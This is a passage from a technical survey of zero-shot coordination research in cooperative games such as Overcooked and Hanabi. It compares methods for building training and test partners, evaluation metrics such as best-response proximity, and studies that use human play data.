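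The heavy diversity weight probably did harm because the diversity term treats all agreement alike. If everyone can tell that a card is safe to play and useful, good partners should agree to play it. Once partners already differ wherever the game leaves them a real choice, they can differ more only by playing worse. Including some less skilled partners can still help training. Fictitious co-play benefited greatly from adding half-trained checkpoints to its skilled partners, whereas a heavy diversity weight makes the whole population less skilled.

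### Choosing test partners by the responses they need

Test partners have the same problem as training partners. Twenty of them may all need the same kind of teammate, and a cooperator that happens to suit them will then look better than it is. Wang and colleagues found that self-play populations with different seeds, training settings and network designs still learned similar behavior, so new seeds alone make a weak test. ZSC-Eval instead builds test partners in four steps:

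1. The program draws random rewards for events, much as HSP does, with at most three nonzero weights, and adds them to the game's own reward.
2. For each set of weights, it trains a partner together with a best response that receives only the game's reward. It discards pairs that never deliver a soup.
3. It counts what each best response does in play, such as picking up dishes or filling pots, and selects partners whose best responses have different counts.
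4. It adds a half-trained checkpoint of each selected partner.

This produces up to 194 candidates, from which the program selects 20 or 30 test partners per kitchen.

The third step uses a score called best-response diversity. Let θᵢ be the list of event counts for the best response to partner i. The program fills a table K with the dot products Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ and takes its determinant, which for two partners is K₁₁K₂₂ − K₁₂K₂₁. Suppose the only events are loading and serving, and the counts are scaled so that the squares of the counts in each list sum to 1.

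| Best response to partner 1 (loading, serving) | Best response to partner 2 (loading, serving) | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.64 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Under this measure, a second partner that needs the same help as the first adds no diversity, however differently it moves. The measure is closer to the idea of a coverage set than a count of the partners' own actions is. But it still relies on events that the designer chose, so it misses differences in route, as HSP's selection does. The determinant is also always 0 when a set has more partners than there are kinds of event, so a short list of events can't be used to rank large sets.

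### Comparing each score with the best possible one

A cooperator that earns 40 points with a skilled partner and 8 with a slow one may be doing equally well with both. Best-response proximity divides the cooperator's score by the score of the partner's best response:

proximity(c, p) = J(c, p) / J(best response to p, p)

If the best possible scores are 50 and 10, both proximities are 0.8. Raw averages hide this, and they can even reverse a comparison:

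| | Best possible | Cooperator A | Cooperator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the skilled partner | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Score with the slow partner | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Average score | 30 | 24 | 26 |
| Average proximity | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

B has the higher average score because the skilled partner contributes most of the points, but B almost completely fails with the slow partner. Like regret, proximity depends on a good estimate of the best possible score. If training finds only a mediocre best response, the estimate is too low and the cooperator looks better than it is.

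Wang and colleagues combine the proximities with an interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. This keeps a few odd results from dominating, but it can hide failures. A cooperator with a proximity of 0 for five of 20 partners and 0.8 for the other 15 has an ordinary mean of 0.6 but an interquartile mean of 0.8. Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting the spread of the middle half, but that leaves out the same five partners.

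### How the rankings move

To see which test partners best predict results with people, Wang and colleagues collected games from 145 people in two kitchens and ranked five methods by score.

| Kitchen and test partners | HSP | MEP | Fictitious co-play | COLE | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring, people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
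| Coordination Ring, human proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Coordination Ring, self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Counter Circuit, people | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Counter Circuit, ZSC-Eval partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Counter Circuit, human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Counter Circuit, self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

ZSC-Eval's partners gave rankings closest to those with people, with rank correlations of 0.9 in the first kitchen and 1.0 in the second, Counter Circuit. The human proxy reached 0.9 and 0.6, and self-play partners reached 0.7 and 0.1. Plain self-play came last in every ranking, which makes the rankings look more alike. When it is left out, the correlation between the rankings with people and with self-play partners in Counter Circuit falls from 0.1 to −0.8, because HSP and COLE trade first and last place.

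Results also depend on the kitchen. The methods differed little in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, two of the most common test kitchens, where even self-play did well. Differences were larger in kitchens where cooks have to share space and equipment, and larger still with several recipes. Across nine kitchens and three population sizes, HSP came first in 13 of 27 comparisons, MEP in eight, TrajeDi and COLE in two each, and fictitious co-play in one. E3T, which trains the cooperator with a mixture of its own policy and random actions instead of a partner population, came first in the remaining one. A paper that tested in only a few kitchens could therefore report almost any of these methods as the best.

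The effect of partner skill is often hard to see in raw scores. Wang and colleagues split the test partners at their median self-play return and found that the methods fell further short of the best possible score with the more skilled half. Larger training populations also helped less with skilled partners. The researchers suspect that the methods don't produce enough different experts, even in larger populations.

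In Hanabi, the method that scores best with one set of test partners can score worst with another. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* tested six methods in the two-player game. Off-belief learning, the method that ADVERSITY builds on, averaged 23.80 points with agents from separate runs of the same method, the highest of the six. It averaged 3.80 with the 40 self-play agents, the lowest of the six, while ordinary self-play averaged 7.68. Off-belief learning leads separate runs to the same convention, which helps only with partners that follow it.

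### When the test partners come from the training recipe

HSP's training partners and ZSC-Eval's test partners both have random event rewards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but point out that ZSC-Eval restricts the rewards and selects partners by their best responses. Even so, the same kind of partner, such as a cook who fills pots but never serves, can easily appear in both training and testing.

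An invented example shows how such an overlap alone can decide which method ranks higher. Suppose HSP's cooperator has a proximity of 0.8 with partners like those in its pool and 0.5 with others, while a competing method has 0.6 with everyone. HSP averages 0.71 if 70 percent of the test partners resemble its pool, which beats the competing method, but only 0.56 if 20 percent do, which falls below it. The two methods tie when a third of the partners resemble HSP's pool.

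The results with people suggest that the overlap isn't the main reason for HSP's success. HSP also came first with people in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, it came second in ZSC-Eval and third with people, but it also came second with the human proxy, which doesn't use event rewards. These are only two of the nine kitchens, and ranks don't show whether the overlap inflates HSP's lead.

A football game provides a second, weaker test of whether agents do better when their training and test partners are made the same way. Three players attack a goal defended by one player and a keeper. The test partners have random rewards for passing, catching and shooting, and HSP also trains with random-reward partners. HSP had a proximity of 0.80, compared with 0.81 for TrajeDi and 0.78 for both MEP and fictitious co-play, and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlapped heavily. This suggests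 that making training and test partners the same way does not always give a large advantage.

Results from the Ring kitchen of the TALENTS study add to the concern, because direct training clearly beat GAMMA there only when the training and test partners had the same kind of rewards. To test the effect of this overlap directly, researchers could train cooperators on several kinds of population and test each one on every kind, as Loo and colleagues did with three other methods. Readers could then compare scores on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of partner.

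### The same methods with a limited view

Most of these comparisons let both cooks see the whole kitchen. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, retrained six existing methods in a cooking game called Burrito, where each cook could see only the 7-by-7 area around itself. They selected 12 test partners per kitchen with ZSC-Eval's procedure but reported raw scores:

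| Method | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 141.6 | 57.1 | 21.9 | 48.3 |
| MEP | 115.9 | 58.2 | 17.6 | 51.1 |
| E3T | 55.3 | 44.5 | 21.0 | 27.5 |
| ERS | 101.0 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 48.9 |
| GAMMA | 163.3 | 57.7 | 19.8 | 48.5 |
| GOAT | 165.5 | 61.5 | 19.0 | 77.3 |
| PIP | 249.0 | 78.1 | 25.4 | 125.8 |

ERS trains with partners transformed by learned symmetries of the game, which change how a partner plays but keep its expected score about the same. PIP, the researchers' own method, trains a generator like GAMMA's with extra information from both cooks' views, and its cooperator learns to predict where a partner it cannot see is and what that partner will do next.

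Among the six older methods, GOAT had the highest average in three kitchens but came fifth in Forced Coordination, where the differences were too small to mean much. Its lead over GAMMA was negligible in Open and large in Ring. GAMMA scored higher than GOAT in a limited-view version of Counter Circuit, 350 points to 326. It also beat GOAT in a mining game with a different set of test partners.

Yang and colleagues then repeated the experiment in the Open kitchen with full views during training. The cooperators also had full views in the test, but the 12 test partners still had limited ones. Despite the extra information, GAMMA's score fell from 163 to 143 and GOAT's from 166 to 103, while PIP's hardly changed. The researchers suggest that partners with limited views search or wait when they can't see their teammate, behavior that cooperators trained with fully sighted partners had never encountered.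 A population's composition therefore also includes what the partners can see, which a list of methods and seeds leaves out.

The table ranks modified versions of the methods. Yang and colleagues used eight self-play runs for fictitious co-play, a quarter of the original number, and a smaller population for ERS to save computation. They also removed the parts of GAMMA and GOAT that used information outside the cook's view. The changes are reasonable, but the researchers made them while testing their own method. They probably don't account for all of PIP's lead, which is large in three kitchens, because 66 people also scored higher with PIP than with GAMMA or GOAT.

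### What a paper has to report

The number of partners means little unless readers also know how the partners were trained and how well they play. A pool of 36 could come from 36 separate training runs or from 12 runs with three checkpoints each, and these pools give a cooperator different practice. A paper should report the number of runs and checkpoints separately, along with the partners' self-play returns and what they can observe. It should also give the cooperator's total training steps and its practice per partner. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether a larger pool failed because its partners were repetitive or because training was too short. Researchers who rerun an older method should say what they changed and try to give it the same number of partners and as much tuning as their own method.

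A paper should describe how the test partners were made and whether any training population came from the same process. It should report scores separately for each kind of test partner, since an average over all of them depends on how many of each kind the researchers included. Each partner's best known score should appear next to the cooperator's. In Forced Coordination, for example, the seven methods in the Burrito study scored between 17.6 and 25.4 points, but a reader can't tell from these scores alone whether all seven cooperated badly or whether much higher scores were impossible with these partners. The paper should also report the worst result, because a good average doesn't help a person the cooperator can't work with.

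## Whether varied states and environments can replace varied partners

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that agents in Overcooked fail with strangers mainly because they encounter situations they never saw in training. The methods so far mostly assume that the cause is a difference in conventions. But a stranger may cook exactly as the agent does and leave a plate where the agent never saw one in training, and that alone may make the agent fail. If Gessler, Ellis and colleagues are right, an agent in Overcooked mostly needs practice in more situations, and varied partners are just one way to provide it.

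In the Button Game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N bulbs. The bulb's number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can guess correctly whichever button Alice prefers, without any prior agreement. Yet agents from ten self-play runs failed with one another, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with all ten Alices.

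### Widening the starting states

To test the explanation in the original Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues kept self-play but changed where episodes start:

1. The program pairs ten agents in every combination and stores every tenth state from their games.
2. Each agent then trains only with its own copy, starting each episode from a randomly drawn stored state.
3. The program repeats this ten times, so the stored states keep up with the agents' behavior.

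The agents never train with one another, and they get no more practice than ordinary self-play agents. The table gives average returns for ten seeds.

| Kitchen | Ordinary starts: self-play / cross-play | Varied starts: self-play / cross-play | Gap between the two, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 | 2, then 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 | 0, then 1 |
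| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 | 118, then 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 | 61, then 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 | 104, then 44 |

Two of the five kitchens had no gap to close. In the other three, the gaps add up to 283 points with ordinary starts and 123 with varied ones, so varying the starts removed a little over half of the total. That is a lot for a method with no diverse partners, but Gessler and colleagues overstate the result when they say they nearly closed the gap in all layouts. In Coordination Ring, 60 percent of the gap remained. Cooks there have to agree on a direction of travel, so a real clash of conventions could plausibly explain what was left.

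The test also favored these agents. The stored states came from games among the same ten agents that the researchers later paired for the cross-play scores, so each agent had practiced in situations that its test partners produced. Sharing one set of starting states may also have led the ten agents to develop similar habits. Pairing them with ordinary self-play agents from new seeds would have been a harder test.

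### When only one cook knows the recipe

In the original game both cooks see everything, so neither has anything to tell the other. Gessler and colleagues built a new version, OvercookedV2, in which the required recipe changes and cooks see only nearby squares. In their new kitchens, only one cook can see a sign showing the recipe. A wrong delivery can reduce the score.

The kitchens differ in how the second cook can learn the recipe. In the "grounded" kitchens, the first cook can press a button that displays the recipe, for a small penalty. The "test-time" kitchens have no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct, so they could work out a code as they go. In the "demo" kitchens, the first cook can show the recipe only by starting to cook it. Self-play agents found more efficient solutions, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter as a private signal.

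| Kitchen | Varied starts, self-play | Varied starts, cross-play | Ordinary self-play agents, cross-play | Fictitious co-play, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 156 | −17 | −55 | 46 |
| Grounded, ring | 165 | −16 | −12 | 6 |
| Test-time, simple | 161 | −55 | −81 | 6 |
| Test-time, wide | 137 | −12 | −30 | 23 |
| Demo, simple | 170 | 112 | 36 | 1 |
| Demo, wide | 192 | 60 | 40 | 13 |

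Varied starting states helped substantially only in the simple demo kitchen, where any partner can understand what an ingredient in the pot means. In the first four kitchens, the agents still lost points on average with partners from other seeds. The meaning of a signal on the counter depends on the pair using it, and an agent doesn't learn another pair's signals by practicing from more starting states.

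Fictitious co-play did best in those four kitchens, but its average score was only 6, close to the 0 that an agent would score by never delivering anything. Its cooperators also did poorly with copies of themselves, scoring between 22 and 95. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population and suggest that a larger one might help. The color-scrambling method of Hu and colleagues, applied here to ingredients, also scored near zero in the first four kitchens.

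### A noisy copy as the partner

E3T, one of the methods in the earlier benchmark comparisons, gets unusual situations from random actions. While the cooperator c trains, its partner chooses action a with probability

p(a) = (1 − ε) · c(a) + ε · u(a)

where u is a policy that acts at random. The mixing ratio ε sets how often the partner departs from what a copy of the cooperator would do. At 0 this is plain self-play, and at 1 the partner is no help at all. With ε = 0.3, six equally likely random actions and a copy that always has one preferred move, the partner does something else in a quarter of its steps. Only about one stretch of ten steps in 18 goes by without a surprise.

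E3T also has a second network that predicts the partner's next action from its recent behavior. Yang and colleagues describe a cooperator that receives this prediction along with the current state. The system trains in one stage, without a pool of partners that must be built first.

Random actions can't give the partner a different convention, though. Suppose the cooperator in the meeting game always goes East and ε is 0.4. Its partner goes East 70 percent of the time and to each of the other three points 10 percent of the time. After a mismatch, East is still the partner's most likely next move, so the cooperator learns to stay at East and wait. This works when the partner has gone elsewhere at random, but the cooperator scores nothing with a partner who always goes West.

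Published results for E3T are hard to reconcile. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, the TALENTS study, E3T averaged 549 points, second only to TALENTS. In the next method's evaluation, E3T's cross-play return was barely above that of ordinary self-play in one kitchen and below it in two others. The studies used different kitchens, test partners and amounts of training, any of which could explain the difference.

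### Penalizing states

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, aim for variety with more structure than noise. The name is slightly misleading, because the method doesn't block anything. Every state remains reachable, but a second policy, which serves as the partner, loses reward for getting close to certain states. Its reward becomes

r − α · Σ 1 / (distance to penalized state + a small constant)

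where the sum runs over the penalized states, usually just one, and α sets the size of the penalty. The partner knows which states carry the penalty and trains with its own copy, so it learns to do the job some other way. If the penalized state lies on the short route to the pot, for instance, it may take the long one. The cooperator earns the ordinary reward and knows nothing about the penalties. It plays half its games with its own copy and half with this partner.

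Penalizing a state that the task depends on, such as picking up a plate, would produce a useless partner. The program therefore estimates how much each penalty lowers the pair's return, ΔV, and draws states with probability proportional to exp(−β · ΔV). The exponent β rises from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, if penalizing one state lowers the return by three points more than penalizing another, the program draws the first about 5 percent as often as the second.

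This method needs no stored population, but it still relies on varied partners, because one network plays a family of them, each with its own hidden penalty. This is close to HSP, which gives partners random rewards for events, except that a designer doesn't have to list the events.

The best evidence for state blocking comes from a game where four players start in the middle of a small grid and have to cover four goals, which they can divide in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves but 77 with agents trained from other seeds. In the same cross-play test, E3T scored 131, fictitious co-play 236 and state blocking 957. Fictitious co-play used ten self-play runs, which would cover only about eight of the 24 divisions if all were equally likely. E3T's use of noise helped little, as one would expect when the difficulty is deciding which player covers which goal.

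In Overcooked, state blocking had the highest cross-play return in four of the five standard kitchens. In the fifth, Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary self-play scored 499 and state blocking scored 493. An ablation found that the gain depended on both the penalized partner and the cooperator's own copy. Without the penalized partner, the method still had E3T's random actions and action prediction, but its average cross-play return fell from 279 to 126, the same as E3T's. Without the copy, it fell to 145.

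These comparisons probably overstate the method's advantage. Kang and colleagues tuned α and the number of penalized states separately for each kitchen, using the same cross-play scores that they report. Some rival methods also look undertrained. MEP, with a population of only four, scored 40 when paired with copies of itself in Asymmetric Advantages, where ordinary self-play reached 500.

Forty people then played one-minute games with seven methods in all five kitchens, 35 games each, without knowing which agent they had. State blocking scored highest in every kitchen, had the fewest collisions per delivery and got the best ratings for coordination. The margin over E3T was much narrower than in cross-play, however:

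| Method | Average cross-play return | Deliveries per human–AI game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| Fictitious co-play | 224 | 1.4 |
| MEP | 108 | 2.1 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |

Fictitious co-play did far better than E3T when its agents were paired with agents from other seeds of the same method, but far worse when they were paired with people. If these figures are representative, cross-play between seeds of one method poorly predicts how well its agents play with people, which weakens the case that Gessler and colleagues base on cross-play alone.

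### Many kitchens and one partner

A program can also vary the kitchen itself. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, train one cooperator in self-play across a huge number of generated tasks, maximizing

E_m[J_m(c, c)]

where J_m is the return in task m. All tasks share the same rules and rewards and differ only in how they begin, including where everything stands. Formally, then, this is state coverage taken much further than Gessler and colleagues took it.

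The researchers first tried randomizing starting states in a game where two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and have to enter different green squares. In the fixed version, agents trained by self-play settle on a habit such as "red goes up, blue goes down," which fails with a partner that has the reverse habit. When the agents and squares are placed randomly, a fixed direction stops working, and the agents have to use the positions they see. The resulting agent scored 0.931 with new partners in the fixed version, although it had never trained on that layout. A perfect response would have scored 0.955.

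The result weakened when there were more ways to succeed. Jha and colleagues added a pair of pink squares so that agents could split up over either color, which raised the number of workable strategies from two to four. The score with new partners fell to 0.404, a loss of most of the reward, but it was still higher than with population training (0.251) or ordinary self-play (0.083).

For Overcooked, the generator takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, scatters pots, onions, plates and serving points along them, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. Training excluded the original five kitchens but used their floor plans. After 3 billion steps, the agent trained on generated kitchens had higher cross-play returns in the original five than agents trained in those five with ordinary self-play, fictitious co-play or E3T. In 100 other new kitchens,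 the fictitious co-play and E3T agents scored zero.

Eighty people played in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, 40 in each. The cross-environment cooperator scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T. People still rated it above E3T, and it collided with them least. They also rated a version with 100 million extra steps of practice in the test kitchen significantly better than E3T. Jha and colleagues think that their agent gave way to people even when this lost points, whereas E3T kept working on the task. Giving way is useful in nearly any kitchen with nearly any partner, so it is the sort of habit an agent could learn by training in varied kitchens.

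### Combining partners and kitchens

The first attempt to vary both partners and environments went badly. When Jha and colleagues trained with E3T's noisy partner (ε = 0.5) across generated kitchens, the average cross-play return in the five standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. Training reward reached only about half its usual level. They suspect that random partners in constantly changing kitchens made the training signal too noisy, and that the network needed more capacity and more time.

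Zhang and colleagues made the combination work with two changes. First, they replaced the noisy copies with separately trained partners. They trained self-play agents across generated kitchens, saved six of them at three stages of training, much as in fictitious co-play, and trained the cooperator with these 18 partners, also across generated kitchens. Second, they trained the cooperator's network to predict the next state of the game from its memory and its own action. The next state also depends on what the partner does, so a good prediction requires keeping track of the partner.

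The clearest results come from a foraging task in which two agents have to stand on the same one of two goals, much as in the meeting game. All methods did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Ordinary self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved. Cross-environment self-play did well with moved goals but worse with new partners, and when both the partners and the goal positions were new, it scored about half as much as the combined method. Training in varied environments had evidently not stopped separate runs from forming different conventions.

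In Overcooked, the combined method had the highest cross-play return in both the standard kitchens and 100 new ones. In a study with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, it also scored significantly higher than five other methods, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating. The comparison did not include E3T or state blocking, the strongest competing methods in the other human studies.

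The experiment doesn't firmly establish how much each ingredient contributed. The only real ablation removed next-state prediction, which clearly lowered cross-play returns. The evidence for varied partners comes from the comparison with cross-environment self-play, and the evidence for varied kitchens comes from the comparison with fictitious co-play. Neither of those baselines had the prediction task, so those differences could partly reflect prediction. The experiment also can't show that prediction fixed the earlier failure, because the partners changed as well.

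The partners were not unusually varied. Zhang and colleagues measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between partners' actions, and their population averaged 0.30 across the standard kitchens, compared with 0.31 for fictitious co-play, 0.34 for MEP and 0.43 for CoMeDi. The cooperator learned mostly to recognize skill. A simple classifier could tell from the cooperator's memory whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. The cooperator adapted to its partner's skill, using the nearest pot with a capable partner and making sure that at least one soup got finished with a poor one.

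*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) had already varied both kitchens and partners, but with a different aim. It chose them by difficulty. The partners are frozen earlier versions of the cooperator, and the kitchens come from a set of 6,000 generated ones. For each partner, the program lists the kitchens where that partner and the cooperator scored lowest together. It picks the partner whose list has the lowest score, then usually one of the harder kitchens on that list.

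The curriculum did better with a human proxy in five unfamiliar kitchens than self-play in randomly drawn kitchens, which is close to what Jha and colleagues do. Choosing kitchens by low score also did better than choosing them by regret in all five. As in the cooking experiments of Villin and colleagues, this may be due more to poor estimates of regret than to regret itself. The generator checked that cooks could reach everything they needed, because impossible kitchens would otherwise have had the lowest scores. But earlier versions of one agent differ mainly in skill, so the curriculum is better suited to finding awkward kitchens than unfamiliar conventions.

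### Conventions that conflict in familiar states

These results make much of the earlier Overcooked evidence ambiguous. A cooperator that beats self-play in the standard kitchens may have learned to handle several conventions, or it may only have stopped freezing when a plate is in an unexpected place. Either could raise its average score. The past checkpoints used in fictitious co-play, for example, also lead the cooperator into states that experts never reach, and that alone could explain much of their benefit. Direct observations of behavior are more convincing, such as the MEP cooperator circulating in either direction depending on where the person stood.

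The scores are still valid, especially those with people, since someone who gets more soup served is better off whatever the reason. Gessler and colleagues did not test their varied-start agents with people, so nobody yet knows how much of the benefit of a partner population their method would deliver. Because it takes less compute, future comparisons should include it as a baseline.

More coverage can't make separately trained agents choose the same convention when several good ones conflict. Suppose two pairs train in the meeting game, and their training includes practice from every possible mismatch. Pair A, which normally goes East, learns that after a mismatch both players go where the first player last was. Pair B, which normally goes West, learns that both go where the second player last was. Either rule repairs every mismatch in one round when both players follow it.

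When the first player from A plays with the second player from B, the first goes East, the second goes West, and each then stays put because its rule is to wait for the other. When the first player from B plays with the second player from A, the two swap places every round. Both mixed pairs score zero over ten rounds, although each player has practiced every situation it meets. Self-play settled on a new convention in each new state it covered. To learn that some partners give way and others don't, a cooperator has to train with both kinds.

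## Training with and without human data

Simulated partners can teach a cooperator that some partners give way and others don't, but they can't show how many people do one or the other. Recordings of people can. If D is the distribution of the ways people play, a designer wants the cooperator c that maximizes

E_h[J(c, h)]

where the average runs over people h drawn from D. A simulated population replaces D with a guess, and the cost of a wrong guess varies a great deal.

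Recordings of human play add little to training when they only correct how common each habit is, but they add a lot when people have habits that the simulated partners lack. In the ten-round meeting game, a cooperator that guesses once and then copies its partner's last move scores 10 or 9 with anyone who stays at one point. If 70 percent of people stay at East, a designer with recordings can train the cooperator to start there, for an average of 9.7. Without recordings, the first guess is arbitrary, but the average still can't fall below 9. Some people might instead alternate between East and West, which no simulated partner does. A copying cooperator that starts at East would match them only once in ten rounds, while one that had practiced with this habit could recognize it after two rounds and score 9.

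### Training with a clone

Carroll and colleagues introduced the standard way to use recordings, which later papers call behavioral cloning play:

1. Pairs of people play the game, and the program records them. The researchers kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long.
2. The program trains a clone d to predict the recorded actions, by maximizing Σ ln d(aₜ | sₜ) over all recorded states s and actions a.
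3. It freezes the clone and trains the cooperator by reinforcement learning to maximize J(c, d). The cooperator begins with self-play, and the clone gradually takes over as its partner.

The clone learned from 64 hand-picked features, such as the positions of the nearest onion and the other player, because there were too few games for it to learn from a full picture of the kitchen.

In the ideal case, d(a | s) is the share of recorded visits to state s in which players chose action a. This pools everyone into one average player. Suppose half the people in the meeting game always go East and half always go West. A clone without memory goes East half the time in every round, which nobody in the recordings does. Every cooperator that goes only East or West averages 5 with this clone, so training with it does not reward learning to follow a partner.

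Clones also make mistakes in situations that the recordings don't cover. Some repeated one action indefinitely, such as walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that makes a clone act at random after three steps in the same place. Even with this rule, the clones scored far below people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. A planner that used one clone as its model of its partner got stuck in loops when it played with the proxy, although the proxy was trained on the other half of the same recordings. The planner did well only when it had an exact model of its partner.

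Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one of three agents. The cooperator trained with the clone scored significantly higher overall than the agents from self-play and a jointly trained population. It scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other two agents in the rest. In Coordination Ring, it led when it carried a plate, keeping to the shorter route, but tended to follow the person's direction when it carried onions.

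The clone's realism may not explain all of this. A clone also acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so the cooperator encounters a wider range of states, which helped on its own in the previous section's varied-start experiments. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because their jointly trained population also did badly with people, but that population had only three members. A more direct test would be to clone a simulated agent from the same number of games and train a second cooperator with that clone.

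### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues compared fictitious co-play with behavioral cloning play in a study of 114 people recruited online. Each person played 20 one-minute episodes, four in each of five kitchens, with agents in a shuffled order. After every two episodes, they rated their preference between their last two partners on a five-point scale.

Agents trained with fictitious co-play delivered the most soups on average and did at least as well in every kitchen as agents trained with the other methods. In the table, t is their lead divided by its standard error.

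| Fictitious co-play compared with | Lead in deliveries | Lead in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | t = 12.3, p < 0.001 | t = 4.9, p < 0.001 |
| 32 agents trained together | t = 8.2, p < 0.001 | t = 2.5, p = 0.011 |
| Behavioral cloning play | t = 7.8, p < 0.001 | t = 2.0, p = 0.047 |
| Fictitious co-play without past checkpoints | t = 14.4, p < 0.001 | t = 3.0, p = 0.003 |

The lead over behavioral cloning play is clear in deliveries but marginal in preference, where it would not be significant after a strict correction for four comparisons. People significantly preferred behavioral cloning play to the agents trained together (p = 0.003), although the two delivered about as many soups. Human data may therefore have made the agent more pleasant to work with, but no more productive, than a population trained without recordings.

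The agents' behavior helps explain the scores. The fictitious co-play agent spent more time moving than the others in every kitchen but Forced Coordination, which suggests that it blocked people less. Where there were two pots, it used them almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favored one. This is odd for the agent trained with a clone of people, because in the earlier study by Carroll and colleagues, the clone-trained agent had learned to use both pots in Asymmetric Advantages.

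The later version may have had too little data. Strouse and colleagues split 25 recorded games between the clone and the test proxy, which left the clone about two and a half games per kitchen, or ten minutes of play at the speed of the human study. Carroll and colleagues' clones had roughly three times as much. The number of partners also differed, since one cooperator trained with a single clone and the other with 96 policies of varying skill. The study is good evidence that an agent trained without human data can beat the cloning method of the time. It can't show that recordings add nothing, because the clone-trained agent didn't have a comparable variety of partners.

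Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the diversity of one method with the human-like play of the other. They cite *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021), in which a cooperator trained with several clones worked more robustly with held-out agents, though this result still needed to be tested with people.

The meeting game shows why several clones could help. With one clone for the people who go East and another for those who go West, an agent benefits from following its partner. However, each clone learns from only part of the recordings, and the designer must decide how to divide them. Carroll and colleagues argue that the clones in a population need not each be accurate, as long as together they cover the range of human behavior.

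### Steering a generator with a few human games

GAMMA, the generator that turns random codes into partners, can learn from recordings of people without anyone sorting them into groups. Liang and colleagues tried this in two ways. They trained one generator on human games alone. For the other, they started with the generator trained on games between MEP partners and steered it toward people:

1. The encoder converts the human games into codes, and the program calculates their average, z̄.
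2. The program adjusts the generator by training it further on the human games.
3. It then draws partner codes from a bell curve centered on z̄ instead of zero, with the same spread as before.

Because the spread stays the same, the cooperator still meets varied partners, but more of them resemble people. The 80 people in the study gave these average scores:

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
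|---|---|---|
| MEP partners | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generator trained on MEP games | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| One clone of human play | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generator trained on human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generator trained on MEP games, steered by human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Steering produced the highest average in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues claim gains of 60 and 43 percent over the most competitive earlier methods, but the scores in the table show gains of 20 percent over MEP in Counter Circuit and 9 percent over the single clone in Multi-strategy Counter. The gain in Multi-strategy Counter was not significant (p = 0.43).

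The paper reports no statistical test for the most important comparison here, between the steered generator and the one trained only on simulated games. Its standard errors imply a gap of 10.0 ± 3.6 points in Counter Circuit and 4.8 ± 4.1 in Multi-strategy Counter, so only the first looks larger than chance would explain. Even for that gap, the uncertainty may be understated, because some of the study's p-values are as small as 10⁻¹¹³, which raises the same doubt about repeated measurements as in the GOAT study. According to the hyperparameter list, cooperators also trained for 150 million steps with human data and 100 million with simulated data.

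The single clone did surprisingly well in Multi-strategy Counter, where it beat every population used without a generator. This reverses the result of Strouse and colleagues, but Liang and colleagues had a smaller fictitious co-play population and, in Counter Circuit, 15 recorded games instead of five. Multi-strategy Counter also has two recipes, which gives a simulated population more ways to miss something that people do.

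Replacing the clone with a generator trained only on human games helped in Counter Circuit (p = 0.01). In Multi-strategy Counter, the generator-trained agent had a lower average score than the clone-trained agent, though not significantly, and people still rated it more favorably. A generator has more to learn than a clone, so a shortage of games can hurt it more. In an early round of testing with only 11 human training games in Multi-strategy Counter, adjusting the whole generator produced a cooperator that scored 34 with people, while adjusting only the decoder produced one that scored 104. Liang and colleagues later found in simulation that a stronger penalty for unusual codes largely fixed the problem.

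### Imitators that follow a description

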